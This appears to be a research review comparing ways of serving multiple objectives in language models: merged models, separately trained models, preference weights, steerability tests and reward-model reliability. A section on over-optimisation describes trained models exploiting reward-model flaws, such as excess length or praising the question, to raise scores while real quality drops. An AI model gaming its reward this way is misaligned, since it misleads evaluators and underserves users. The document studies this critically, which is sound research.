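| factuality and relevance | 0.27 / 0.15 | 0.28 / 0.77 | 0.35 / 0.82 |
| completeness and relevance | 0.61 / 0.12 | 0.82 / 0.56 | 0.86 / 0.61 |
| factuality and completeness | 0.16 / 0.23 | 0.17 / 0.82 | 0.20 / 0.85 |

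Even the rewarded soup scored higher than separate training everywhere, but the hypervolumes aren't a fair comparison because, as noted earlier, the MORLHF fronts had far fewer models. The inner products look even stranger, since an average shouldn't fall to a fifth because there are fewer models to average. The figures would make sense if the calculation added up the scores of two or three models and then divided by the 11 settings used for the merges. Correcting the divisor would give MORLHF about 0.83 and 0.84 in the first and third rows, almost the same as Bone Soup, but only 0.44 in the second.

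The charts are more informative here because readers can compare the methods model by model. Xie and colleagues report that Bone Soup came close to MORLHF on factuality and relevance and surpassed it on the other two pairs of objectives. With all three objectives, MORLHF's front dominated the rewarded soup's, which is evidence that plain merging falls short. Bone Soup's front dominated MORLHF's, which suggests that MORLHF isn't an upper limit, although the paper calls it an oracle.

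Part of Bone Soup's advantage may come from steadier training. The model trained on factuality alone drifted quickly from its starting point, so its training had to be stopped early, and it ended with a lower factuality reward than a model trained mostly, but not only, on factuality. The extrapolated ends of Bone Soup's front also beat the specialised models, whereas in the two-parameter example the specialised models win at the ends. That example assumes perfect training, and real specialised models can be too poor to have this advantage.

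Bone Soup's final step, which moves a model further from the starting model than training did, may also have helped. Xie and colleagues found that this step improved the Pareto front for helpfulness and harmlessness. It might improve a rewarded soup or a MORLHF model too.

### Random seeds and random mixtures

Reinforcement learning can give different results when only the random seed changes, so Xie and colleagues tried three seeds for question answering. With all three, Bone Soup scored higher than the rewarded soup and close to MORLHF, sometimes above it. This is some evidence that Bone Soup is better than the rewarded soup, but not of how much better. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all three runs a quarter of the time. Testing three trade-offs makes such a coincidence less likely, but by less than three unrelated tests would, because tests that share a reward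 can share a trained model.

Another experiment strengthens the case for mixed rewards. Xie and colleagues made eight other versions of the matrix B, choosing the mixtures at random while keeping one reward dominant in each. They ranked these alongside three ordinary versions of Bone Soup and the rewarded soup. The rewarded soup came last of the 12 on every pair of objectives. The version selected by the short training runs had the best average rank, 3.7, but one of the random matrices averaged 4.0. Using a mixture therefore seems to matter more than which mixture is used.

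### MAGE

If Bone Soup's models were already on the true front, no method could improve on them. In October 2025, a team with the same first author tested this indirectly with Merge-And-Guide (MAGE), which steers a Bone Soup model as it generates text. For each objective, a value model estimates the final reward each possible next token would lead to. MAGE multiplies the language model's probability for each token by exp(γV), where V is the value estimate and γ sets the strength of the guidance, and picks the token with the highest result.

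The value models are either explicit or implicit. Explicit ones need their own training, which took an average of 22 GPU-hours each. Implicit ones need no further training because they use the difference between a fine-tuned model's predictions and the starting model's. MAGE can run a value model for each objective, but merging them into one makes generation much faster. The table gives hypervolumes from Xie and colleagues, on a different scale from the earlier ones.

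| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Helpfulness and humour | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 5.84 | 8.39 | 2.03 |
| Rewarded soup | 6.05 | 8.54 | 2.05 |
| MOD | 6.22 | 8.22 | 2.02 |
| RiC | 1.99 | 3.52 | 2.65 |
| Bone Soup | 6.87 | 9.46 | 2.56 |
| MAGE, merged implicit | 7.17 | 9.65 | 2.72 |
| MAGE, merged explicit | 7.04 | 10.09 | 2.50 |
| MAGE, separate explicit | 7.18 | 10.95 | 2.58 |

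The best version of MAGE beat Bone Soup by 4 to 16 per cent, although merged explicit guidance made the summaries slightly worse. A wider search over possible continuations raised the hypervolume for summaries to 2.93 but nearly doubled the generation time. Bone Soup's models were therefore not the best attainable for a developer who can run at least one further network at generation time, as MAGE does. Because MAGE relies on that addition, its results don't show that merging alone can match the best attainable models.

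MORLHF looks 1 to 4 per cent worse than the rewarded soup in the table, but its fronts had only five or six models. In the two-parameter example, six models of either kind have a hypervolume of about 0.75, compared with 0.80 for 11 merges. That 6 per cent difference comes almost entirely from the number of models and is larger than any of MORLHF's deficits. The reference points differ, so this is only a rough guide, but MORLHF might well have beaten the rewarded soup with equal numbers of models. Bone Soup's lead over MORLHF, at 13 to 26 per cent, is harder to explain by the number of models.

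The inner products show the same oddity as before. Multiplying MORLHF's figure for helpfulness and humour, 0.071, by 11/6 gives 0.130, exactly MOD's figure. MORLHF's low inner products in both papers are therefore poor evidence that separate training serves users badly.

### Other comparisons

Tests by other teams are less favorable to plain merging. In He and colleagues' experiments with MOC, described earlier, MORLHF had a larger hypervolume than the rewarded soup on both pairs of objectives, despite having fewer than half as many models.

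Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, help to explain why the two approaches differ. They train the specialised models for m steps, merge them, restart every model from the merge and repeat. If m = 1, one round with preference weights wᵢ gives

Σ wᵢ(θ − η∇Lᵢ) = θ − η Σ wᵢ∇Lᵢ

where Lᵢ is the loss on objective i and η is the step size. The right-hand side is an ordinary step on the combined loss, so merging after every step is the same as MORLHF. Merging only once, at the end, gives a rewarded soup. The specialised models drift apart between merges, and the difference between the two methods comes from this drift.

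For losses with a single smooth minimum, Ghari and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the final model can be from the best one. This limit shrinks towards zero as training continues if m = 1, but grows if the models are merged only once, at the end. The growing limit is consistent with the two-parameter example, where merging perfectly trained specialised models still leaves a loss of 0.9, but it doesn't prove that the model gets worse. Ghari and colleagues report that their method gives better results than both extremes in designing molecules, generating DNA sequences and summarising text. However, it needs the preference weights before training starts, so it loses the rewarded soup's main advantage.

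*MapReduce LoRA* (2025) also compares repeated merging with rewarded soups, in image and video generators. Its merges of two models show the usual gradual trade-off. In one image generator, as the share of the model trained to follow instructions about objects rose from 0 to 40 per cent, the merged model's score on that skill rose from 0.76 to 0.83 and its human-preference score fell from 23.4 to 22.7. Both scores were still well above the base model's 0.68 and 21.8.

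The strongest claims against merging go further than the evidence for them. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes rewarded soups, along with several other methods, as fundamentally limited in what they can express, but the comparison it uses to illustrate the problem is with DPO, which trains a model directly on preference data. Jia, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *RecSoup*, argue that plain averaging is unsuited to recommender systems, where accuracy conflicts with variety. In models specialised for each goal, they found that the two main directions of parameter change during training accounted for less than 45 per cent of the variation. They conclude that the models don't share the simple linear structure that merging relies on. This finding is a reason for concern, but an indirect one, because models can change in many directions and still merge well. A direct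 test would compare a merge's rewards with those of the models that went into it, as the Mistral figures allow.

### A fairer comparison

The most useful new experiment would train a dense set of MORLHF models, one for each of the 11 usual settings of two objectives, and compare them with 11 merges. Both sets would then have the same size, and the evaluator could compare the two models for each user directly:

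d(μ) = g_μ(model trained on μ) − g_μ(merge for μ)

A positive d means separate training would have served the user better. The evaluator could then split that loss into a front shortfall and a mapping shortfall, as described earlier.

The methods should be compared twice, once with the same number of training steps for every model, to measure how much quality merging loses, and once with the same total number of steps for every method, to find which makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. That total should include Bone Soup's short runs to choose β. According to Xie and colleagues, each value tried takes a fifth as much training as a rewarded soup, so trying three adds 60 per cent. Every method should also have the option of the final step away from the starting model, and the results should include the KL divergence from that model, so that a method can't win just by moving further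 from it.

Error bars matter because many of the gaps between methods are small. Bone Soup's inner product for factuality and relevance was 0.82, against 0.77 for the rewarded soup. If each method's score had a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds, the difference between their three-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.024. The gap of 0.05 would be only about twice that, too small to rule out chance with so few runs.

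The full experiment is feasible. Shi and colleagues report that this kind of training takes 18 hours with three parallel workers on a 7-billion-parameter model. If one model takes that long, 11 settings with five seeds each would take about 3,000 worker-hours. A team with less computing power could train MORLHF models at equal weights only and use more seeds. In the two-parameter example, the rewarded soup's loss is close to its maximum at equal weights, so a shortfall should be easiest to detect there. Bone Soup also needs checking at the two ends, where it can be compared with the specialised models from an ordinary rewarded soup.

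## Whether a preference weight does what the user means by it

The comparisons of merged and separately trained models assume that a user who enters 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness wants the highest weighted sum of the two rewards. Few users will have a formula in mind, and the numbers can reasonably mean at least three things.

If preference weights are read as exchange rates, they specify how much of one reward the user would give up for the other. For example, weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness make 3 points of helpfulness worth 7 of harmlessness. This is still the usual meaning in research. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes maximising the preference-weighted reward, averaged over the possible weights, as the standard choice for a model that takes weights as an input.

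If the weights are a target, the user wants rewards in the proportion 7 to 3. He et al. built MOC around a stricter version of this idea, which penalises normalised rewards that differ from 0.7 and 0.3.

On the importance reading, the user means only that helpfulness matters more, and might have entered 0.6 or 0.8 on another day. Xie and colleagues mention the example of Bing Copilot's modes, which had names such as "More Accurate" and "More Creative". Those names convey about as much as this user meant, without numbers.

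A small front is enough to separate the exchange-rate reading from the target reading.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum at 0.7 and 0.3 | Helpfulness as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 | 0 | 5.25 | 100% |
| B | 7 | 3 | 5.8 | 70% |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 50% |
| D | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 33% |
| E | 0 | 9 | 2.7 | 0% |

Under the exchange-rate reading, the user should get C, even though its two rewards are equal. Going from B to C loses 1 point of helpfulness and gains 3 of harmlessness, and this user would accept any gain above 2.33. Under the target reading, the user should get B. The importance reading doesn't determine which model the user should get. It mainly requires that a user who enters 0.3 for helpfulness get a less helpful model than one who enters 0.7.

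How the two readings of the weights differ depends on the shape of the front. Here, reading them as an exchange rate gives a more balanced model than reading them as a target, but in the fishing game it gave a more extreme one. If the front were a quarter circle centered on the zero point, the two readings would agree for every user.

The target reading also requires scores with a meaningful zero, which reward models don't provide. If a developer adds 4 points to every harmlessness score, the exchange-rate reading still selects C. But B's rewards become 7 and 7, a 50 per cent share, and A is now the model closest to 70 per cent.

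MOC is a compromise between the two readings. If the rewards in the table are divided by 10, B meets the target exactly, but A and C are also within the penalty's tolerance of 0.1. The choice among the three would then depend on the weighted sum, MOC's other training aim, which favours C.

### Copying the weights into the merge

In a rewarded soup with λ = μ, a weight of 0.7 places the merge 70 per cent of the way towards one specialised model in parameter space, whatever rewards result. This rule doesn't directly apply any of the readings above. In the two-parameter example, with both rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the merge has rewards of 0.91 and 0.51. On this scale, it is the best merge for a user who means the weight as an exchange rate, because the two specialised models have equal advantages. But a user who wanted rewards in a ratio of 7 to 3 would need a coefficient of about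 0.77.

The main evidence for copying the weights is the captioning test by Rame and colleagues, in which λ = μ came close to the best weighted sum. That test used one pair of fairly similar rewards, and how the team normalised them may have helped. If each specialised model scored worst on the other's reward, setting the worst score to 0 made their advantages roughly equal, and copying the weights should work in that case.

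Xie and colleagues tested the rule on Bone Soup. They kept its backbone models, each trained on a mixture of rewards, but merged them with λ = μ instead of calculating λ from μ. In question answering, the result was worse than a rewarded soup for factuality and completeness, slightly better for the other two pairs of objectives, and worse than the full method for all three pairs. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the result less favorably, saying it fell below the rewarded soup despite having better backbone models.

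This is weaker evidence against λ = μ than it looks. The backbone models were trained on mixtures of 0.6 and 0.4, so as the user's weight on factuality goes from 0 to 1, the effective weight goes only from 0.4 to 0.6. This narrow range lowers scores in the two-parameter example, where the average over all users is −1.92 for Bone Soup, −2.33 for a rewarded soup that copies the user's weights, and −2.35 for the backbone models merged with λ = μ. The experiment shows that a developer must match the coefficients to how the ingredients were trained. It can't show that λ = μ is wrong for specialised models, because Bone Soup's own formula gives λ = μ for them.

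RecSoup, the recommender system by Jia and colleagues, is a better test because it merges specialised models, one trained for accuracy and one for variety. It first prunes the models' parameter changes to reduce conflicts. A small learned function then turns μ into λ. This function is trained, with the specialised models fixed, to reduce the preference-weighted loss on a small part of the data. Jia and colleagues tested three kinds of recommender on three datasets, at the usual 11 settings of the weights, with and without the learned function. Each cell gives the hypervolume with λ = μ, then with the learned function.

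| Recommender | Films | Groceries | Toys and games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.668 / 0.709 | 0.600 / 0.609 | 0.542 / 0.576 |
| GRU4Rec | 0.605 / 0.650 | 0.273 / 0.331 | 0.421 / 0.432 |
| TiSASRec | 0.613 / 0.690 | 0.470 / 0.484 | 0.612 / 0.615 |

The learned function did better in all nine cases, by 0.5 to 21 per cent. In the paper's second comparison, between an ordinary rewarded soup and a version of RecSoup without pruning, it again did better in all nine cases, by up to 11 per cent. Some of the gaps are tiny, the paper reports no variation between runs, and many of the tests share models, but a better result in all 18 cases is unlikely to be luck.

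It is less clear whether the learned function gives users what they asked for. Replacing it with λ = μ lowered the controllability score C in only one of the table's nine cases and raised it in two. When fairness between male and female users replaced variety as an objective, C was 0.71 with λ = μ and 0.67 with the learned function. Hypervolume doesn't depend on which user receives which model, so the gain in hypervolume must come from reaching different merges. Jia and colleagues note that the function can amplify or suppress an objective beyond the weight the user entered, so part of the gain may come from moving further from the starting model, as in Bone Soup's final step. The paper doesn't report the most relevant figure, the weighted sum for each user, which the function was trained to improve.

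The evidence suggests that λ = μ is a convenient default that can often be improved on, at least in small recommenders. A developer can do better without a learned function by measuring the rewards of a few dozen merges and storing them in a table. A program can then look up the merge with the highest weighted sum for one user and the merge with the closest ratio for another, but someone has to decide which criterion to use for each user.

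### Amount, evenness and side effects

Rank agreement is a suitable test when the user means the weights as relative importance, since it checks only the order of the rewards. A user with a target in mind needs a test that also measures whether the rewards move by the requested amount, whether equal changes in the weights have equal effects, and whether other qualities stay the same.

The two-parameter example is perfectly ordered but uneven. On the rescaled rewards, moving the coefficient from 0 to 0.1 raises the first reward by 0.19, while moving it from 0.9 to 1 raises it by only 0.01. A user would find the control very sensitive at one end and almost unresponsive at the other. A developer could space the merges so that the first reward rises by 0.1 at every step, but the last step would then cut the second reward by 0.53. Only a straight front allows even steps on both rewards. Evenness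 also depends on training, since a weak KL penalty can make models trained on weighted sums switch abruptly as the weights change.

Changing a preference weight can also change qualities that the user didn't mention. In the question-answering experiment described at the start, the weight on relevance also affected the length of the answers. A user who wanted more complete answers might accept that, but one reading on a phone might not.

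Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, developed a test for amount and side effects. Their task was rewriting a text to order, for example to make it harder to read and slightly longer. They place every text in a "goal space" with four dimensions, which are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Simple rules such as word counts give each text a score from 0 to 1 on each dimension. If z₀ is the original text's position, z* the position the user wants and ẑ the position of the model's rewrite, then

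steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

miscalibration = (size of the error along the requested direction) / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (size of the error at right angles to the requested direction) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Zero is the best score for steering error, miscalibration and orthogonality. Miscalibration measures how far the rewrite undershoots or overshoots the requested change, and orthogonality measures side effects. Suppose a text scores 0.4 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. A rewrite that scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.7 for formality has a steering error of 0.32. Its miscalibration is 0.33, because it covered only two thirds of the requested distance, and its orthogonality is 0.83, because most of its movement was in formality.

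Chang and colleagues drew 64 texts from a pool of 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, novel extracts and plot synopses, and set 32 goals for each. Each goal changed three of the four dimensions by 0.1 to 0.7. They spread the texts and goals evenly over the goal space, because ordinary chat logs contain many requests to make a text longer and more formal but few to make it shorter and more formal. The prompts used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, and the scoring grouped changes into the same broad bands so that the vagueness of these words wouldn't lower a model's score.

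Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Larger models better judged how much to change the text, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects barely shrank with size. The lowest median orthogonality was 0.718, which corresponds to a rewrite about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

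Some side effects followed ordinary associations between qualities. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 also made it more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions. More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but left large side effects. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the goal also helped, but each doubling of the number of rewrites cut the median error by at most 0.031.

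The team then used reinforcement learning to train the smaller Llama model on two dimensions, difficulty and formality. The figures below are averages on texts that were not used in training.

| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| before training, best of 128 rewrites | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
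| trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error worked well for the amount but did not reduce side effects on average. The untrained model had an unfair advantage on side effects because it copied the original in 13 per cent of cases. In the last two rows, training on either measure alone made the other much worse, so a test needs both.

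Chang and colleagues also report that training nearly closed the gap in side effects between requests that moved the two qualities together and requests that moved them apart, from 0.114 to 0.005. Most of the narrowing came from the easier requests getting worse, with orthogonality rising from 0.216 to 0.322, while the harder ones improved only from 0.330 to 0.317.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, looked for a much wider range of side effects. Their SteerScope suite uses 15 metrics, including measures of fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to misuse. On two Gemma 2 models, they compared 23 methods, mostly forms of activation steering, which alters a network's internal numbers while it writes to bring out a chosen concept. They tested methods with adjustable strength at many settings and plotted the side effects against how clearly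 the concept came through. Side effects generally grew with strength. Any activation method that expressed the concept more clearly than a well-written prompt also did more damage elsewhere.

The table shows three methods on the 2-billion-parameter model. Both scores run from 0 to 2, and the losses are in how well the answer addressed the user's instruction.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Gain, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss, other languages |
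|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR, an activation method | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

All three methods still worked in languages other than English, but their side effects grew. An evaluator who measured only the intended change would have missed this.

Neither study tested merged models. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, so they offer a way to test merges but no evidence of how well merges would do. SteerScope's main lesson is to compare methods over a range of strengths, because a merge that changes the rewards very little will have few side effects, just as the copied texts did.

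Chang and colleagues assume in their steerability measures that every goal is attainable, which is reasonable for the length and formality of a text but often false when models are merged for conflicting rewards. In the rescaled two-parameter example, an equal merge has rewards of 0.75 and 0.75. Suppose the user shifts 0.2 of the weight to the first objective and expects rewards of 0.95 and 0.55. The merge with λ = μ gives 0.91 and 0.51. Its miscalibration is zero and its orthogonality is about 0.20, but the orthogonality isn't a fault in the control, because no model in the example can reach the goal. An evaluator should therefore find the attainable model closest to the user's goal and measure the error from there.

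For an exchange-rate user, there is no requested amount to miss. The right measure is the mapping shortfall.

### Asking people for their weights

All of this assumes that people can choose sensible weights. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) calls setting weights by hand challenging and instead learns them from users' choices. In each round, the system shows the user two explanations, the best one under its current estimate of the weights and another that also scores well but differs noticeably. The user picks one or expresses no preference, and the system adjusts its estimate.

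A user's choices between models can also narrow the weights to a range, without the user having to name a number. In the table of five models at the start of this section, an exchange-rate user who prefers B to C must give helpfulness a weight above 0.75. If the same user also prefers B to A, that weight must be below about 0.86.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applied this approach to ratings by 80 people who had compared language models' answers. It used up to four comparisons from each person, choosing pairs in which neither answer was better on every quality. For 78 of the 80 people, at least one set of weights fitted all their choices. No weighted sum could explain the other two people's choices, so for them the procedure ranked answers only when one dominated the other. The result is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that people think in weighted sums, because the procedure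 used only 180 comparisons, just over two per person, and a weighted sum can easily fit two choices.

People may find words easier than numbers. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) present a system that infers a person's preferences from their choices and describes them in plain language, which the person can then correct. In two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 participants and one on choosing films with 449, the corrections improved the system's predictions of unseen choices. People can evidently improve a description of what they want, even if they couldn't have produced the weights behind it. He et al. similarly suggest adding a small module to MOC that would translate instructions in ordinary language into weights.

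Merging allows an even simpler option, because making extra merges takes little compute. The system could answer a few of the user's own prompts with five different merges and let the user keep the one they like best. This avoids the question of what a preference weight of 0.7 means. But it takes more of the user's time, and a few answers may not show how a merge typically behaves.

None of these studies asked people to enter weights for a merged model and then checked whether they liked what they got.

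### An experiment to separate the readings

To find out what people mean by their weights, researchers could ask each participant to enter weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, then choose from two menus of five models. The first menu is the table at the start of this section. The second has a straight front, with rewards of (10, 0), (7, 3), (5, 5), (3, 7) and (0, 10). The readings lead to different predictions for a participant who entered 0.7 and 0.3.

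| Reading | Choice from the first menu | Choice from the second menu |
|---|---|---|
| exchange rate | (6, 6) | (10, 0) |
| target | (7, 3) | (7, 3) |
| importance | no fixed choice | no fixed choice |

The second menu is necessary because a participant who chooses (7, 3) from the first might be an exchange-rate user whose real weight is 0.8. Choosing (7, 3) from both menus would rule that out, because the first choice requires a weight on helpfulness between 0.75 and 0.86, and the second requires exactly 0.5. Similarly, no fixed ratio can explain choosing (6, 6) from one menu and (10, 0) from the other.

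To test the importance reading, participants would repeat the exercise for several tasks, such as a medical question and a wedding speech. If the weights express only importance, people should choose more helpful models for tasks where they give helpfulness a higher weight, without following either of the other patterns. Some participants would also enter their weights again a week later. If the same person's weight for the same task typically moves by 0.1 or more, there is little point in a system that responds precisely to the difference between 0.7 and 0.8.

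The researchers could collect a large pool of scored answers to each prompt and assemble sets with the right averages, so they wouldn't need a merged model with exactly these fronts. Half the participants should see only the answers and half should also see the scores, because seeing scores of 7 and 3 might prompt people to match them to their weights. With 200 participants in each half, the researchers could estimate the share who follow each pattern to within about 7 percentage points.

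If most people treat the weights as an exchange rate, developers should choose λ to maximise the weighted sum. If most treat them as a target ratio, developers should fix a zero point for each reward and choose the merge whose ratio is closest to the target. If most use them only to express importance, a button marked "more helpful" would probably serve them better than a box for entering a number such as 0.7.

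## Whether the reward scores measure what people want

A preference weight multiplies a reward score, whatever the user means by the weight, and hypervolume and rank agreement depend on the same scores. In most tests of merged language models, these scores come from reward models, usually the same ones used to train the systems being tested. A method can therefore score well either by serving users or by exploiting errors in the reward models, and a chart of rewards looks the same in both cases.

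### Over-optimisation

Researchers call the second case over-optimisation. As Lambert describes it, the reward model's score keeps improving during training while actual quality, judged by people or a separate evaluation, eventually gets worse. In a milder form, the model comes to feel wordy, flattering or rigid, but nobody can point to a measurable fault.

Suppose people compared answers of 20 to 100 words and mostly preferred the longer one. A reward model trained on their choices may still reward length at 300 words, which most readers would find too long, because its training data had few answers of that length to correct the mistake. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards 300-word answers because they score highest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, notes that reward models can become biased towards length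 and that many evaluators now control for it.

The survey also describes measuring over-optimisation by scoring the same answers with a second reward model that was not used in training. If the training reward rises by 1.5 points and the held-out reward rises by 0.5 on the same scale, two thirds of the apparent gain does not appear in the held-out reward.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several rounds of training, updating the reward model between rounds with fresh feedback from a "gold-standard" reward model that stood in for people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Experiments on merging usually train against fixed reward models, so they lack even this partial correction.

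Over-optimisation with several rewards has been studied less. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) leaves that case to future research. A second reward can sometimes show that a model is exploiting the first. When the news summaries described earlier shrank to four tokens, their faithfulness score rose but their coverage score fell. This works only for faults that one of the other rewards happens to detect.

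### The graders in the assistant tests

Reward models can be rough measures of what people prefer. In the assistant task that Xie and colleagues used for Bone Soup, the helpfulness and harmlessness reward models are both built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In 72.6 per cent of test pairs, the helpfulness model gave the higher score to the answer that people had chosen. The harmlessness model did so in 73.7 per cent. Guessing would match people's choices in 50 per cent.

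The humour model is a small text classifier trained to distinguish jokes from other text, and the paper doesn't report its accuracy. Such a model can learn to recognise the form of a joke, but a text can have that form without being funny or suiting the question. He and colleagues graded MOC with the same kinds of reward models.

Both teams also capped answers at 128 tokens, roughly 95 words. Many recipes and travel plans would not fit, so the scores partly reflect how well a model begins an answer. But the cap also stops a model from raising its score by writing at great length.

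An accuracy of 73 per cent may understate how good a reward model is, because the human choices contain errors too. Suppose that 85 per cent of the recorded choices match what people would prefer on reflection. If the model's errors are independent of the errors in those choices, a model that matched people's considered preferences 83 per cent of the time would have a measured accuracy of 73 per cent. But the figure may also overstate how well the reward model works in this evaluation, because it was measured on ordinary answers in a dataset, whereas the evaluation applies the model to answers that training has pushed towards high scores.

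### What the errors mean for small differences

Random errors in reward scores mostly average out. If a reward model's error has a standard deviation of 1 point per answer, the typical error in an average over 1,000 prompts is about 0.03 points.

Systematic errors in a reward model do not average out, however many prompts the evaluator uses. Suppose the helpfulness model gives answers that begin by praising the question 0.3 points too many, and one method's answers begin that way 30 percentage points more often than another's. The first method then gains 0.09 points of helpfulness and about 0.045 points on the average inner product. That is enough to reverse some published comparisons, such as the one for helpfulness and humour, where the rewarded soup's inner product was only 0.04 higher than MOD's. Only a much larger bias could explain Bone Soup's lead of 0.41 over the rewarded soup for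 helpfulness and harmlessness.

Even a genuine lead in reward may be too small for people to notice. A simple statistical model gives a sense of scale. If the difference between two answers' rewards and the difference in how much people like them follow a joint normal distribution, an agreement rate a implies a correlation of

ρ = sin(π(a − ½))

For a = 0.73, ρ is about 0.66. At that value of ρ, if one method's answers score higher than another's by 0.2 standard deviations of the reward difference, people would prefer them only about 55 per cent of the time.

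### GPT-4 as the judge

Xie and colleagues added a check that didn't rely on their reward models. They showed GPT-4 a question with one answer from Bone Soup and one from the rewarded soup, and asked it to rate both from 1 to 10 for factuality and, separately, for relevance. Bone Soup scored higher across the preference weights they tested.

This is useful support because GPT-4 had not supplied the training rewards, but the check covered only one pair of objectives in question answering. It left out MORLHF and the whole assistant task, where the reward models look weakest. GPT-4 was instructed to try to avoid equal scores, which can turn a negligible difference into a win. It was also instructed to check the answers against the supplied context, but the published template has slots only for the question and the two answers. Unless the question slot also held the source passages, GPT-4 had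 nothing to check the answers against.

Xie and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models can be unbiased evaluators. More recent checks suggest that this depends on what the models are asked to judge. In *SHARD* (2026), a much newer model, Gemma 4 31B, agreed 76 per cent of the time with the majority of three crowd workers about which of two answers was more helpful. The test had only 50 samples, so the true figure could easily be 12 points higher or lower. The workers agreed with each other only moderately, with a κ of 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

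Model judges do better on simpler questions. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a language model judging whether a text contained a particular concept agreed with a human annotator 94 per cent of the time. A model judge may therefore be adequate for checking whether an answer contains a joke, but considerably less adequate for detecting small differences in helpfulness.

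An evaluation that uses two model judges still needs human raters, because a shared bias can make the models agree. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), the scores of two model judges had a correlation of 0.875, but agreement among those judges and three human raters was a more modest κ of 0.53.

### When people and GPT-4 disagreed

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known human test of merging for personal preferences. It trained six specialised models, one for each side of three choices: elementary or expert, concise or informative, and friendly or unfriendly. A user picked one side of each choice, and the system merged the three matching models. The main baseline, Prompted-MORL, was a single model trained by reinforcement learning on all eight combinations, with the preferences written in the prompt. Another baseline used multitask training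 to imitate answers that GPT-4 had selected.

GPT-4 and 24 crowd workers compared the methods' answers on each of the three preferences, and the method that won on more preferences won the comparison. The table gives each method's average win rate, excluding ties, against the five other methods in the study.

| Method | GPT-4 | People, as published | People, from the detailed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
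| Merged models | 55.2% | 55.3% | 54.2% |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.5% | 58.7% | 57.2% |
| Multitask training | 53.0% | 52.2% | 57.5% |

GPT-4 ranked merging first, but people didn't. Some of the published win rates don't match the counts in the paper's appendix, so the last column gives rates recalculated from those counts. In that column, multitask training and Prompted-MORL are level, and merging is last of the three.

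In direct comparisons with Prompted-MORL, GPT-4 preferred the merged models by 174 to 154, while people preferred Prompted-MORL by 86 to 67, with 87 ties. Neither lead is large enough to rule out chance. The disagreement is still a warning, because GPT-4 was judging models trained with reward models that had learned from its own preferences. Jang and colleagues also used average reward on the 50 prompts from the final evaluation to choose which version of each model to test.

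The study didn't test whether people notice graded weights. Each preference was either on or off, so nobody compared a setting of 0.6 with one of 0.7.

### Evaluations since 2025

The closest recent work is *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, estimates a person's preference weights from choices between pairs of outputs and uses them as merging coefficients. The team built libraries of 16 to 29 specialised models for summarising radiology reports, captioning images and writing stories. Language models simulated people with particular tastes, such as a librarian who likes clear and accessible stories. Each simulated person made the choices that set the coefficients, then judged the results on new inputs. This is an improvement on grading with the training reward, because the judges were separate from the models and metrics that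 supplied the rewards.

The table shows how often the simulated people preferred the personalised merge after 100 choices, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the outputs.

| Compared with | Radiology summaries | Captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| an equal merge | 91.7% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| the starting model | 76.8% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| a model trained directly on the person's choices | 37.9% | 7.9% | 36.1% |

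The first row is good evidence that changing the coefficients changes the output in ways a separate judge detects. For stories, the advantage over an equal merge also held when gpt-oss-20b was the judge, although that model had supplied some of the training rewards.

In the summaries column, the personalised merge beat the equal merge more easily than it beat the starting model. Training 29 models for higher rewards and averaging them may therefore have produced summaries that these judges liked less than the starting model's. This is only weak evidence, because Shen and colleagues warn against comparing the rows.

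The last row appears to favour training a separate model for each person. This may be because some simulated people cared about qualities that none of the rewards measured. It may also reflect over-optimisation, because the separately trained model learned from the same judge that later graded it and could adapt far more freely than a merge. With 500 choices, the personalised merge won 57.6 per cent of the comparisons on summaries and 49.0 per cent on stories, but still only 16.0 per cent on captions.

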